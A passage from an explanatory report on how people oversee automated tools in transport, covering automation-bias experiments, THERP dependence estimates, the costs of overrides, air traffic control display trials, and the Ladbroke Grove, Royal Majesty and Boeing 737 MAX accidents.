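Training can reduce some of these errors. In a second experiment, Skitka tested 144 students, alone or in pairs, with an aid that again failed to announce six events and gave six wrong instructions. Students who learned about automation bias and how to avoid it followed an average of 2.59 wrong instructions, compared with 3.84 for those with ordinary training. That training made no difference to the number of events they missed.

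Telling students in that experiment that they must verify every instruction did not significantly reduce errors, and neither did displaying the word "Verify" beside each one. Adding a second crew member did not help either, although this person also had to solve multiplication problems, to imitate a co-pilot's other duties. A second signature may therefore add almost nothing if the second person sees the same prompt and assumes that the first has checked it.

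### The warning horn on British trains

After a British train driver presses the button to silence the Automatic Warning System's horn, a yellow and black disc in the cab remains as a reminder, but the driver still has to brake.

The horn sounds the same for a red signal as for a yellow one, which tells the driver to prepare to stop at the next signal. On a busy line, a driver following another train may pass one caution signal after another. Each time the horn sounds, the driver presses the button, and often the next signal has cleared before the train reaches it. Over hundreds of repetitions, the driver learns that pressing the button stops the noise and prevents unwanted braking. Very few of those occasions require an emergency stop. Pressing the button can then become a reflex that no longer depends on having read the signal.

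On 5 October 1999, a commuter train passed a red signal at Ladbroke Grove in west London and collided with an express, killing 31 people. The commuter train's driver had pressed a button to acknowledge the warning horn for the red signal and carried on. Lord Cullen's public inquiry concluded that the driver had probably believed the signal allowed the train to proceed, because it was hard to see and low sunlight was shining on it. The driver died, so nobody could establish whether pressing the button had been a reflex. But the horn sounded the same for yellow and red signals, so it could not have corrected a belief that the signal was yellow.

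An earlier crash shows that the horn was useful. At Southall in 1997, an express with its warning system switched off passed two caution signals without slowing, then hit a freight train, killing seven people. A working horn might have drawn the driver's attention back to the signals.

After these two crashes, John Uff and Lord Cullen held a joint inquiry into train protection. They recognised that a driver can cancel the warning and then take no action, which is a central weakness of the warning system. By the end of 2003, the railway had fitted many signals with a further system that applies the brakes if a train passes a red signal or approaches it too fast, whether or not the driver has cancelled the warning.

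### How much protection remains

Reliability engineers have a way to calculate what happens when one error makes another more likely. The Technique for Human Error Rate Prediction (THERP), set out in a 1983 handbook for nuclear power plants, has five levels of dependence between one action and the next. Yang and Park (2026), in *Updating the Dependency Equations Proposed in THERP Using Experimental Data*, show that its formulas are all versions of one equation:

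miss rate = *a* + (1 − *a*) × *N*

Here *N* is how often the person would miss an error when judging alone, and *a* is the degree of dependence, from 0 to 1. One way to read the equation is that the person repeats the tool's mistake in a fraction *a* of cases and judges independently in the rest.

THERP was designed for successive human actions, such as two settings made by the same operator. Applying it to a tool's error followed by a person's check goes beyond that purpose, so the results are illustrations rather than predictions. The table uses an error rate of one wrong output in 1,000, or ten in 10,000. It compares a fairly good checker, who would miss 10% of these errors when working alone, with an excellent one, who would miss 1%.

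| Dependence | Miss rate | Errors accepted per 10,000 outputs, *N* = 10% | Errors accepted per 10,000 outputs, *N* = 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | *N* | 1.0 | 0.1 |
| Low | (1 + 19*N*)/20 | 1.5 | 0.6 |
| Moderate | (1 + 6*N*)/7 | 2.3 | 1.5 |
| High | (1 + *N*)/2 | 5.5 | 5.1 |
| Complete | 1 | 10 | 10 |

With high dependence, the fairly good checker accepts 5.5 errors instead of one, and with complete dependence, all ten. Replacing the fairly good checker with the excellent one cuts the number of accepted errors tenfold if the check is independent, but hardly at all if dependence is high. An employer who hires better controllers but still has them only click to confirm may therefore gain very little.

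The experiments roughly indicate which rows are realistic. In Skitka's first experiment, students missed 3% of the unannounced events without the aid and 41% with it, which corresponds to a dependence of about 0.39. For the wrong instructions, it is about 0.65, assuming students without the aid would almost never have made the same mistake. On Layton and colleagues' third flight, the rise from one pilot in ten to four in ten gives 0.33, though from very few pilots. THERP puts moderate dependence at about 0.14 and high dependence at 0.5, so these values are around the high level.

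THERP's own values are less certain than their precision suggests. According to Yang and Park, the handbook gave no documented basis for them and recommended revising them when data became available. Yet engineers have used them unchanged for more than four decades. In a preliminary analysis of student operators on a nuclear plant simulator, Yang and Park estimated dependence for eight pairs of actions and got values from about 0.2 to 1. Each estimate rests on only one or two trials in which both actions failed, and the list includes no pair without such a trial, which favours high estimates.

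Their analysis also suggests that dependence was lower when the two actions used different areas of the display. This is tentative, but it makes sense that a controller's check of a heading would be more dependent when made on the same screen that produced it. Dependence can also come from shared information, such as the old wind forecast, which the controller could not discover by studying that screen more carefully.

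A check is *independent* if its errors do not come from the same information or output as the errors it should catch. A second automated tool is not necessarily independent. Tan cites research by Kim and colleagues (2025), who found substantially correlated errors across more than 350 language models, including models from different providers. Collision-warning tools are a different technology, but two that rely on the same radar can also fail together.

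The person's own miss rate can rise over time. Mitchell and colleagues draw on Lisanne Bainbridge's 1983 "irony of automation", the idea that the more a system does, the less its operator practises the skills needed when it fails. A controller who would have missed 10% of the errors in the first year may miss more after several years of accepting suggestions, even if dependence stays the same.

### The cost of rejecting correct outputs

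The protection that a person adds by confirming outputs depends on two rates. The *catch rate* is the share of faulty outputs that the person detects and stops in time, and the *false override rate* is the share of correct outputs that the person wrongly rejects.

If one in 1,000 automated outputs is wrong, a million outputs include 1,000 wrong ones and 999,000 correct ones. A person who catches 90% of the errors stops 900. If the same person wrongly overrides just 1% of the correct outputs, they also reject 9,990 of those, or about 11 for each error averted. Assuming that all averted errors would have been equally harmful, and that all needless overrides are equally harmful, overriding reduces total harm only if an error does more than about 11 times as much harm as a needless override.

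Many outputs in transport pass this test easily. A collision, for example, does far more harm than a slightly longer turn. But some needless overrides are dangerous. A driver who brakes hard on a motorway because the car seems to have missed an obstacle may be hit from behind, and a crew who dismiss a real fire warning may lose the aircraft. For each kind of output, the designer has to compare the harm from a needless override with the harm from accepting a wrong output.

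The balance also depends on how many errors the checker catches and how often the tool is wrong. If high dependence cuts the catch rate from 90% to 45% and the false override rate stays at 1%, an averted error has to do 22 times as much harm as a needless override for checking to break even. A person also finds it harder to improve on a more accurate tool by overriding it. If the tool improves to one error in 100,000 outputs and the person keeps the original rates, the figure rises to more than 1,100.

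A controller who overrides less often can sometimes do better overall. Suppose a controller overrides only when the evidence is strong, catching 50% of the errors but rejecting only 0.1% of the correct headings. Per million outputs, this controller stops 500 errors and makes 999 needless overrides. The more active controller stops 900 errors but makes 9,990 needless overrides, which is better only if an error does more than 22 times as much harm as a needless override. Reluctance to override may therefore be reasonable, even though an observer could mistake it for automation bias.

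This does not include the time spent checking. At ten seconds per output, a million checks take nearly 2,800 hours, or about three hours for each of the 900 errors caught. An employer who wants real checks has to pay for that time. If staff get only two seconds per output, they are likely to click to confirm without checking.

With the original figures, only about one override in twelve is right. A manager who reviews them one by one will see mostly mistakes, and may press the controllers to override less without noticing what the few correct overrides prevented. Because most overrides are wrong, a person who disagrees with the tool also has good reason to look again before acting, if there is time. A pilot who doubts a fire warning can check the other five indicators before shutting down the engine, but a driver whose car is drifting towards a lorry has to steer at once.

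## Giving the person the means to evaluate an output

A person who doubts an output needs something to check it against. For a controller checking a suggested heading, that might be the other aircraft on the radar display, a turn the controller has already worked out, or the tool's explanation. The role's designer decides much of this by choosing what the person sees, when the output appears, what comes with it and which answers the person can give.

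### Where the person's view comes from

The driver of a partly automated car sees the road through the windscreen, and so can still see a cyclist the software has missed. A remote assistant sees only what the car sends. Camera video may show the cyclist, but if the car sends only the software's own drawing of the scene, with a box for each object it has recognised, the cyclist is absent, and even an assistant who studies the screen carefully may find nothing wrong.

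A direct view is sometimes less reliable than an instrument. Low sun probably misled the driver at Ladbroke Grove, and on a foggy night a ship's officer learns more from radar than from the window. Controllers in an en-route centre, who handle aircraft at high altitude, never see the aircraft. To catch a wrong output, the person needs a view that isn't distorted by the same fault. Radar shows where an aircraft is now, whatever wind the tool has assumed. It does not show where the aircraft will be in five minutes, so the controller in the earlier example could not catch the error caused by an old wind forecast.

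A display could make that error visible by comparing the tool's earlier predictions with what happened. Gaube and colleagues include such a comparison in their template for air traffic control, as a technology to support the overseer. If the tool predicted that an aircraft would cover 16 nautical miles in two minutes and radar shows that it covered 15, the aircraft is flying 30 knots slower over the ground than the tool assumed. If several aircraft on similar headings are also slower than predicted, the controller has a reason to doubt the wind forecast before accepting the next heading.

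Designers can also make a good source of information harder to use by drawing over it. In *Examining Decision-Making in Air Traffic Control*, Hurter, Degas and colleagues describe a trial for the European research project ARTIMATION in which a coloured map on the display showed where aircraft could safely turn. Controllers warned that the map cluttered the screen and could mask important information on the radar. Letting controllers switch off the overlay avoids part of this problem.

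### Judging before or after the output

People tend to anchor on an output they have already seen, so a designer might hide it until the person has formed a view. *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics* (Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial of this remedy with 48 physicians, 18 of them final-year medical students. Each participant classified 40 recorded heart sounds as normal or abnormal, with graphs of the sound on the screen. Half saw a computer's recommendation before they listened. The other half listened and answered first, then saw the recommendation and could change their answer.

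The researchers told all the participants that the system had been 96% accurate in validation, but they had scripted its recommendations to get worse. Nine of the first ten were right, then six of ten, then five, and none in the last block. In that block, the graphs also came from different recordings than the sounds, which gave the participants another clue that something was wrong.

Average accuracy fell from 81% in the first block to 58% in the last. Every recommendation in the last block was wrong and there were only two possible answers, so each correct answer was an override. Participants therefore overrode 58% of the wrong recommendations and accepted 42%. Those who had judged first overrode 52%, compared with 65% for the others. A gap that large in a single block would arise by chance about nine times in 100, so it is weak evidence that judging first does harm, but the benefit the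 researchers had predicted did not appear.

In the last block, the participants who judged first were right more often before they saw the recommendation than after, because some gave up correct judgements. Their unaided accuracy did not decline significantly during the experiment, but their confidence in it did. Afterwards, only six of the 48 reported noticing that the system had become less reliable. The number rose to 18 when the researchers asked directly about changes in the system.

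Deferring to the system was reasonable for anyone who believed the 96% accuracy figure. Suppose a physician working alone is right 80% of the time and makes errors independently of the system. Over 1,000 recordings, the two would disagree 224 times, and the system would be right in 192 of those cases, or six out of seven. In the last block, however, the system was right in none of the disagreements. Judging before seeing the output lets a person notice a disagreement, but to tell who is right, they also need to know how well the system is working now.

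The first block shows the opposite risk. The system was right nine times out of ten, so participants who accepted everything would have scored 90%. They scored 81%, so they must have rejected at least 9% of the correct recommendations.

How well these findings apply to transport depends on the role. The closest match is a remote assistant who looks at images of an unclear scene and answers a question about it. That person also makes a hard perceptual judgement with little context, and could abandon a correct answer when the software disagrees. A controller's work is less similar. Many different headings may be safe, whereas a heart sound is either normal or abnormal. Participants could replay a recording as often as they liked, but aircraft keep moving while a controller decides. A controller can also consult flight strips or ask the pilot, whereas participants had no vital signs or other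 clinical information. The system's drop from 90% to 0% within 40 cases is also an extreme fault. The trial is good evidence against relying on judge-first alone as a safeguard, but we can't use it to predict how often a controller would catch errors.

*Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence in Air Traffic Management* (Cocchioni, Bonelli and colleagues, 2023) recommends the reverse order, with the system suggesting an action before the controller has decided how to act. The guidelines draw on ARTIMATION and a second European project, MAHALO. The reason may be that participants in the ARTIMATION trial said a suggestion different from their own solution forced them to think twice, and the lost time could put them behind events elsewhere in the sector, the block of airspace they control. This is a sensible concern about workload, but neither project compared how many wrong suggestions controllers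 catch under each order.

A middle option is to show the situation before the solution, without asking the person to record an answer. The ARTIMATION participants watched 45 seconds of traffic before a solution appeared. Similarly, a tool could mark two aircraft as a conflict and show the suggested heading only when the controller asks for it. The gain may be small. In Layton and colleagues' experiment, pilots who had to request suggestions chose the poor route almost as often as those who received them automatically.

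Judging first may still be worthwhile as practice. Schlicker and colleagues suggest that it could preserve diagnostic skills but would take extra time. An air traffic unit could use it in simulator sessions, where the extra time would not delay any flights.

### One recommendation, several options or a range

The ARTIMATION trial compared three ways of presenting the same kind of solution. Its participants were 11 experts, mostly instructors and former controllers, and ten students about to leave training. An algorithm searched for ways to separate aircraft on conflicting paths, and the participants saw the result in one of three forms:

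- *Single solution*: the new trajectories, the instructions to give, and the smallest distance between the aircraft.
- *Heat map*: the solution on top of a map of the trajectories the algorithm had explored, with safe areas in green and conflicts in red.
- *Storyboard*: the solution as a series of steps, with a less efficient alternative and the last workable solution if the controller waited.

All 11 experts preferred the single solution, mainly because they could understand it and decide faster. Six of the ten students agreed, while three preferred the heat map and one the storyboard. Hurter and colleagues noticed that the experts consistently compared the computer's solution with their own and treated their own as the standard it had to improve on. The students gave both solutions equal weight, and more often said that a suggestion that differed from their own made them doubt themselves.

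A single recommendation therefore suits someone who already has an answer to compare with it, because anyone else can only judge whether it looks acceptable. A designer who follows the experts' preference should make sure that future users, including those who trained with the tool, can still work out their own solutions.

A range of options leaves more room for the person's own knowledge. Some participants liked the heat map because it let them find their own route through the green areas and allow for bad weather that the algorithm had ignored. The veteran who knows about afternoon storms over the hills could use such a map, but could only accept or refuse a bare heading. However, participants found the map slow to read in complex conflicts. The tool also still generates the map, so if the wind forecast is out of date, the green areas are in the wrong place too.

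A list of options has the same weakness, because comparing the options can expose a poor one but not an error common to all of them. The COMBI prototype, for example, offers pilots up to three airports. A pilot comparing them may notice that one has a short runway, but would not notice if all three relied on the same wrong fuel estimate.

Raw data avoids the shared error, but people can check only a limited amount of it. In *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025) gave people in psychology and computer science 20 minutes to check an AI system's marks on 82 student answers, which is less than 15 seconds per answer. Many participants tried to check every answer and found this ineffective and frustrating. They felt better about looking for errors where they knew the system was weak, or concentrating on borderline cases. The task has little in common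 with transport except the shortage of time. A controller would likewise do better to know which few headings to check closely, provided that the tool's own confidence is not the only guide for choosing them.

### Whether explanations help people reject wrong outputs

Judging whether an explanation improves oversight requires both the catch rate (the share of wrong outputs a person rejects) and the false override rate (the share of correct outputs they reject). Designers often add explanations in the hope that people will accept more of a system's suggestions, but acceptance is a poor measure of oversight because it counts correct and wrong suggestions alike. Suppose a tool gives a controller 100 headings, ten of them wrong. The controller accepts 80 correct headings and four wrong ones without an explanation, and 88 correct headings and eight wrong ones with it. Acceptance rises from 84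 to 96 and needless overrides fall from ten to two, but twice as many wrong headings reach a cockpit.

In the MAHALO trial, reported in *Personalized and transparent AI support for ATC conflict detection and resolution*, Westin, Borst and colleagues tested explanations on working air traffic controllers. They recruited 34 controllers in Italy and Sweden and analysed data from 32. The controllers first resolved conflicts by hand so that the researchers could model their habits. Some weeks later, each controller supervised 18 short simulations in which two aircraft were on a collision course and a computer suggested how to turn one of them. Some suggestions imitated the controller's own habits, some the group's, and some came from an optimising program that used neither.

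The researchers also varied the amount of explanation. At the lowest level, the controller saw only a line showing the new heading. The next level added a diagram of the speeds and headings that would cause a conflict, and the highest added text that included the tool's target distance between the aircraft.

More explanation had no overall effect on the controllers' responses, though if anything it tended to make them less favourable. The effect seemed to depend on how closely the optimised advice matched the spacing a controller preferred. In one Italian scenario with the fullest explanation, the median change to the advised spacing was zero among the half of controllers whose preferences were closest to the advice, and 2.6 nautical miles among the other half. The explanation showed the intended distance, so controllers who preferred a different one could see the mismatch.

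Westin and colleagues conclude that an explanation should help people decide whether a solution suits the situation, even if they then reject it. This is the right aim for oversight, but the trial does not show that explanations achieve it. The researchers measured acceptance and agreement, not how often people detected dangerous solutions, and detecting a dangerous solution is different from disliking the spacing of a workable one. Controllers can also reject good advice because of where they think it comes from. In *An Empirical Investigation Into Three Underlying Factors Affecting Automation Acceptance*, Westin, Borst and Hilburn examined why controllers sometimes rejected their own earlier solutions when they believed a computer had produced them.

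In ARTIMATION, the richer displays did not improve understanding even by the participants' own ratings. On a five-point scale, average agreement with "I understand why the proposed solution has been generated" was 3.44 in the hard scenarios for all three displays. Participants rated the bare solution easier to understand than the other two displays.

Cocchioni and colleagues conclude that transparency is not necessarily required as long as a system is effective, and that the greatest benefits came from advice that matched controllers' preferences and explained little. That may be true of acceptance and ease of work, but an overseer is there for when the system is not effective. Advice that imitates a controller's habits may also repeat the controller's mistakes, which would make agreement between the two a weaker check.

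A more promising kind of explanation gives the person a fact to compare with their own view. *Towards Transparent Computational Agents for Air Traffic Control* (Procter, De Ath and colleagues, 2026) reports early findings from Project Bluebird, a British programme that includes the air traffic service NATS. Controllers commented aloud while watching two experimental programs direct simulated traffic. The display marked which other aircraft each program had treated as relevant to its decision.

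This was enough to expose one of the mistakes. A rule-based program called Hawk had marked an aircraft as relevant because a faster one behind was catching up with it. The controllers saw that the speed difference was 12 knots, which closes the gap by one nautical mile every five minutes, and judged that the aircraft had never been relevant. They could tell that Hawk had been too cautious because the explanation was a claim about the traffic, which they could check against the two aircraft's speeds.

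The second program, Falcon, planned the paths of all the aircraft together and displayed the complete plans. Controllers saw the value of this but found it "a lot to interpret". The simple display, however, did not help them understand why Hawk kept steering one aircraft that could have gone back to its own navigation. Procter and colleagues do not report how many controllers took part, and the controllers were commenting rather than deciding. The findings therefore show what kind of explanation makes an error visible, but not how often people would catch one at work.

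A detailed account of the tool's reasoning is better suited to review after the event. *A Future Capabilities Agent for Tactical Air Traffic Control* (2026) describes a display that lets controllers replay step by step how a program classified a conflict and chose its response. The display is meant for training and validation, because that much detail would burden controllers unnecessarily in routine operations. Cocchioni and colleagues reserve explanations for tasks without time pressure, and consider it enough in urgent cases to show the resulting distance between the aircraft. For the suggested heading, this supports a display that shows the intended distance and the relevant aircraft, gives the age of the wind forecast on request, and offers a full replay the next day.

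### Room for "neither" and "I cannot tell"

The NTSB has not published the answer options the remote assistance agent in Austin had when the car sent a query about the school bus. If an agent can choose only "Yes" or "No", an agent with a blurred image has to guess, and the car receives the same answer it would get from an agent who was sure.

A third answer, "I cannot tell", is useful when a wrong answer does much more harm than a delay. If wrongly passing a school bus is 1,000 times as bad as waiting needlessly while the car gets a better image, the agent should answer "No" only if the chance of being wrong is below one in 1,000. An agent who is 95% sure there is no school bus should choose "I cannot tell". Without that choice, a cautious agent could still answer "Yes" to keep the car waiting, but the company's records would show a school bus that the agent did not believe was there.

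An answer of "I cannot tell" must trigger a safe response. A driverless car that has already stopped can usually stay where it is while a second person reviews the question, though it may block the road. Staff may also use "I cannot tell" to avoid difficult questions. A high rate of such answers is still useful, because it may reveal poor images or badly worded prompts that a forced "Yes" or "No" would have hidden.

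A person who chooses among recommendations similarly needs a way to reject them all. In the Italian part of the MAHALO trial, controllers could adjust the suggested heading, turn the aircraft the other way or change its altitude, but they could not set the advice aside and move the other aircraft. The Swedish version added a "reject" button that allowed this. Cocchioni and colleagues report that controllers generally liked the freedom to adjust and reject. The researchers believe its benefits outweigh the harm when someone turns an optimal suggestion into a worse one. This is a judgement, not a measured result, and it holds only if controllers do not reject too many correct suggestions.

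Gaube and colleagues list six responses in their air traffic template, which go well beyond a button marked "accept":

| Response | With the suggested heading of 240 degrees |
|---|---|
| Accept | Send the heading as it is |
| Override | Ignore it and use the controller's own solution |
| Modify | Send 250 degrees instead |
| Seek verification | Ask the pilot whether there is a storm on that heading |
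| Disable a function | Switch off heading suggestions and work manually for a while |
| Escalate | Call technical support, or log the case for later analysis |

Seeking verification is the controller's equivalent of "I cannot tell". Aircraft cannot wait in place for the reply, so the controller may first have to separate them more simply. Project Bluebird's simulations required aircraft to be 5 nautical miles apart horizontally or 1,000 feet apart vertically, so a controller who cannot judge the turn might send one aircraft to a different altitude while checking.

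### The air traffic controller's independent picture

Gaube and colleagues treat a controller's decisions to accept or override the tool's suggestions as oversight because they see monitoring as part of the controller's continuous work and not as a separate check. This is convincing as long as the controller knows, independently of the tool's suggestion, where the aircraft are and where they are going.

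Suppose an air traffic controller has followed two aircraft since they entered the sector and knows that a third is about to climb through their altitude, having cleared it to do so a minute ago. When the system suggests a turn to 240 degrees, the controller immediately sees the conflict with the climbing aircraft and picks another turn. If there were no third aircraft, the controller would compare the suggestion with the traffic in the same way and click "accept", and that would also be oversight.

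A prediction tool can take away the controller's mental picture of the traffic. According to the template, such tools can spare controllers the work of simulating flight paths in their heads. That is a benefit, but controllers also use this simulation to know where the aircraft will be. A controller who stops doing it still sees current positions on the radar but has to rely on the tool to learn whether two paths will cross. The tool then supplies both the suggestion and the information needed to judge it. At that point, not every click to accept a suggestion should count as oversight, even though the controller has the same screen, training and authority as before.

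Heavy traffic has a similar effect, and Gaube and colleagues name workload as one reason oversight may fail. The number of aircraft pairs that could conflict grows much faster than the number of aircraft. Ten aircraft form 45 pairs, while 22, the maximum in MAHALO's simulated sector, form 231. Controllers can dismiss most pairs at a glance because the aircraft are far apart or at different altitudes, but the remaining work still increases, which makes it more tempting to leave prediction to the tool.

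Most ARTIMATION participants saw little use for suggestions in conflicts between two aircraft, which they could easily solve themselves. They thought they might be more willing to accept suggestions in complex situations or under a high workload. People therefore want the tool most when they are least able to check it. One controller was reluctant to accept any outside solution, fearing they would be out of the loop and unable to recover quickly if it went wrong.

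One response is to automate other work and leave conflicts between aircraft to the controller. *Eliciting operational requirements for transparent adaptive automation strategies in air traffic control* (Veyrié, Kebir and colleagues, 2026) describes CODA, a digital assistant for non-critical support tasks. It has three modes. In the first it only monitors and informs, in the second it recommends an action and waits for confirmation, and in the third it starts the action and notifies the controller, who can veto it. The mode depends on traffic, workload and estimates of the controller's state, for which the project has studied signals such as brain activity. The controller remains responsible for keeping aircraft apart in every mode, so carelessly confirming a support task should do less harm than carelessly confirming a recommended heading.

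Veyrié and colleagues hope that an assistant that handles routine tasks will free controllers to watch the traffic and resolve conflicts. Their paper covers the design and workshops with expert controllers, but does not measure effects on performance. Handing over routine tasks could also leave controllers less aware of the traffic, if doing those tasks helps them keep track of it. A controller who personally accepts each flight into the sector has to look at it at least once, but no longer has to if the assistant accepts it.

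An employer can also protect a controller's picture of the traffic by limiting how many aircraft each controller handles. In the template, supervisors watch the load on each sector and can split a busy one between two controllers. If 22 aircraft divide evenly, each controller has 11 aircraft and 55 pairs of aircraft to consider instead of 231, although the two must coordinate flights near the new boundary. This requires a second qualified controller, an expense the employer may have bought the tool to avoid.

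## Making the system's limits known to the person

Even a controller with a clear picture of the traffic cannot examine every suggested heading equally carefully. A controller who knows where the tool tends to fail can tell which headings to check most closely. The physicians in the heart-sound trial knew the system's past accuracy but received no warning when it began to fail, and few noticed.

The physicians had *general knowledge* of how the system performs across many cases, but they lacked *knowledge of the moment*, meaning the system's present state. For a driver, general knowledge might be that the car's camera is weak in low sun, and knowledge of the moment that the sun is blinding the camera now. Oversight needs both, because a driver who has only read about low sun must guess whether this evening's sun is low enough to matter, and one who sees only a "camera degraded" light may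 not realise that the car could miss a cyclist.

The table applies this distinction to five limits that a person needs to understand.

| Limit | General knowledge | Knowledge of the moment |
|---|---|---|
| Operational design domain | The system needs painted lane markings | The markings end just ahead |
| Typical faults | An old wind forecast makes predicted positions wrong | This forecast is six hours old |
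| What the sensors cannot detect | Waves can hide a small boat from radar | The sea is rough enough to hide one now |
| Active mode | The receiver can estimate a position without satellites | It is estimating now |
| Last update | The new version turns aircraft earlier | This workstation runs the new version |

Telling a person about a limit helps only if they can recognise it from their seat. An engineer may define the design domain by millimetres of rain per hour, but a driver needs a visible sign, such as having to run the wipers at full speed. Faults also need a visible sign, because some look exactly like normal operation.

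### The Royal Majesty: a fault that looked normal

At about noon on 9 June 1995, the cruise ship Royal Majesty left Bermuda for Boston with 1,509 people on board. An autopilot steered it along a programmed track, using positions from a GPS receiver. About 52 minutes later, the receiver's antenna cable came loose. The receiver switched to dead reckoning, estimating the ship's position from its last known position, speed and compass heading. This estimate did not allow for wind or current. The ship drifted west-southwest while the display showed it on course, and the next evening it ran aground near Nantucket Island, 17 nautical miles from where the officers thought it was.

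Nobody was hurt, but the damage and lost revenue came to about $7 million. According to the NTSB's *Grounding of the Panamanian Passenger Ship Royal Majesty* (1997), the crew did not notice the error for more than 34 hours. The report's timings give about 33 and a half hours from the first loss of satellite data, so the longer figure probably runs from departure. The ship drifted off course at an average of half a knot, too slowly for anyone on the bridge to feel.

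When the receiver switched to dead reckoning, it chirped for one second, then displayed "SOL" (no valid satellite solution) and "DR" (dead reckoning) in small letters. But the receiver was in the chart room behind the main console, and the installer had not connected its external alarm. The receiver also marked its data as invalid, but the autopilot's manufacturer had not programmed the autopilot to check for that mark. The map on the main console therefore looked the same as before.

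The crew made regular checks, but these relied on the same faulty information:

- *Hourly plots*: the officers copied the GPS coordinates onto a paper chart, so the chart agreed with the electronic map.
- *Position alarm*: this sounded if the GPS position differed by more than 200 metres from the autopilot's own dead reckoning. Once the GPS receiver was also using dead reckoning, with the same compass and speed data, the two positions were almost identical.
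- *The master's visits*: the master (captain) compared the plotted chart with the map, and both showed the ship on track.

Evidence independent of the GPS was available. A second receiver, using land-based Loran-C radio signals, showed the ship's correct position at the grounding site. The chief officer saw a buoy on radar and took it for the one at the entrance to the Boston traffic lanes, but glare kept him from confirming this by eye. It was probably a different buoy, which marked a wreck. On the next watch, lookouts reported high red lights, which were on Nantucket. The second officer acknowledged the report but did nothing. He never saw the next buoy but later told the master that he had, partly because the GPS showed the ship on track. When a lookout then reported blue and white water ahead, he again took no action. The depth alarm had also been left at zero. At its usual setting of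 three metres, it might have warned him up to 40 minutes before the grounding.

The officers testified that they had seen "SOL" and "DR" before and knew what both meant. They read coordinates from that small screen every hour, yet did not notice the letters beside them. Their general knowledge was also incomplete. The GPS faults they were used to made the radar map jump and set off the position alarm. They probably took a steady map and a silent alarm as signs that the GPS was working, but these showed only that the familiar fault was absent.

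Training had done little to correct this. The shipowner had bought none of the manufacturer's courses. The second officer had learned the system by reading manuals, watching colleagues and using it under supervision in routine conditions, so he had probably seen very few malfunctions. The NTSB also suggests that the officers may have come to think they no longer needed a second source because the GPS had been reliable for three and a half years.

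### The Boeing 737 MAX: a function the pilots had not been told about

The 737 MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, and they tended to push its nose up when the angle of attack (the angle between the wing and the oncoming air) was high. Boeing added software called MCAS (Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System) to counter this. When a sensor reported a high angle in manual flight with the flaps retracted, MCAS lowered the nose by moving the stabiliser (the horizontal surface at the tail). Pilots could reverse this with switches on the control wheel, but if the sensor still showed a high angle, MCAS acted again five seconds later.

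KNKT's *Aircraft Accident Investigation Report* (2019), the Indonesian investigators' final report on the first crash, says MCAS was meant to make the aircraft handle enough like earlier 737s that pilots would need no simulator training. The investigators said in a statement, quoted in PBS's *Inadequate training contributed to Boeing crash in Indonesia, report finds*, that neither the flight manual nor crew training mentioned MCAS.

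On 29 October 2018, the left angle-of-attack sensor on Lion Air flight 610 read about 20 degrees higher than the right one. The NTSB's *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019) describes the effects in the cockpit. As the aircraft took off, the captain's control column began to shake, which normally warns of a stall. The captain's airspeed and altitude readings were lower than the first officer's. After the crew retracted the flaps, the stabiliser began to push the nose down. The crew corrected the movement, but it returned more than 20 times in the last six minutes. They did not fully counter the last few movements, and all 189 people on board died.

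The pilots had signs of a stall, unreliable airspeed and a stabiliser fault at the same time. To connect these signs, they needed to know that MCAS existed, that one faulty sensor could trigger it, that it would restart after each correction, and that two cutout switches would stop it. They also needed to know that the sensor was wrong at that moment. Boeing had designed an alert for disagreement between the two sensors, but it did not work on Lion Air's aircraft.

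A different crew had flown the same aircraft with the same fault the evening before. They noticed the stabiliser moving by itself, and the captain used the cutout switches. When he turned the system back on, the movement resumed almost at once, so he switched it off again and the crew trimmed the aircraft by hand for the rest of the flight. The Independent reports that a third pilot, travelling in the cockpit as a passenger, helped resolve the problem.

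Knowing how to stop the movement was enough to land that flight safely, but not to explain the fault to anyone else. The captain reported that the speed trim system, an older function, was "running to the wrong direction". According to KNKT, he did not tell the engineer about the shaking column or the cutout switches, and the aircraft flew again the next morning.

Missing information was only one cause of the Lion Air Flight 610 crash. The investigators listed nine contributing factors, including poor communication between the pilots and difficulty with checklists. Cranfield University's *Lion Air Flight 610* quotes one investigator as saying that the crash would not have happened without all nine.

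Nine days after the crash, the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) ordered a change to the flight manual. The new text described the effects of a false angle-of-attack reading and the required response, which was to set the switches to cutout and leave them there. Four months later, on 10 March 2019, a false reading triggered MCAS on an Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX, and 157 people died. The crew apparently knew the procedure but could not complete it. Preliminary data indicate that they discussed the cutout switches and used them after the second nose-down movement. But the stabiliser was still pushing the nose down, and they had to keep pulling on the controls. The data suggest that in the last half minute the switches were no longer in the cutout position and MCAS moved the stabiliser again.

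Boeing assumed that pilots would quickly recognise an unwanted stabiliser movement and respond correctly. The NTSB found that Boeing's simulator tests reproduced the movement but not the shaking column or the airspeed and altitude alerts that a false sensor reading also causes. KNKT adds that the tests moved the stabiliser by at most 0.6 degrees, although MCAS could move it by 2.5 degrees, so the test pilots faced an easier problem than the crews did. A useful description of a fault has to include everything the person will see, hear and feel at the same time.

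### Training on faults and notice of updates

People learn more about a system's faults by experiencing them than by reading about them. Bahner, Hüper and Manzey tested this in *Misuse of automated decision aids* (2008) with 24 people who used an automated diagnostic aid to run a simulated process plant. Participants who had experienced failures of the aid during training later checked its advice more thoroughly than those who had only been told that failures could occur. The experience did not completely eliminate inadequate checking, and the group was small.

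Training should include faults that don't set off an alarm. A ship's officer could practise a simulated passage in which the GPS falls back to dead reckoning, the map stays steady and only the Loran-C position differs. The equivalent exercise for the 737 MAX would combine the shaking control column, the conflicting airspeeds and the repeated stabiliser movements. Instructors should also run sessions without faults, or trainees will learn to expect one in every exercise and may reject correct outputs.

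Software updates can make this training out of date. A driver who has learned that a car brakes late for stationary traffic may find that the new version brakes early or has trouble somewhere else. Past reliability also becomes weaker evidence. A controller may trust a tool after thousands of correct headings, but if an update changes how the tool calculates them, some or all of that evidence no longer applies.

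An update notice should tell the person what the system now does differently, which limits have changed, and what they should do differently as a result. A notice that says only "Performance improvements" is inadequate. The screen should also show which version is running, since a controller may use two workstations on which the tool behaves differently. In an extreme example of poor notice, pilots moving from an earlier 737 to the 737 MAX received no description of a new function that could move the stabiliser.

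Even manufacturers may not know every effect of an update. EASA warns that AI systems can be sensitive to changes in the model. One remedy is to run the old and new versions on the same recorded traffic and compare the results. If the two versions suggest different headings in 300 of 10,000 recorded conflicts, the manufacturer can sort those 300 by type and show controllers typical examples before the new version goes live.

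### Showing the system's present state

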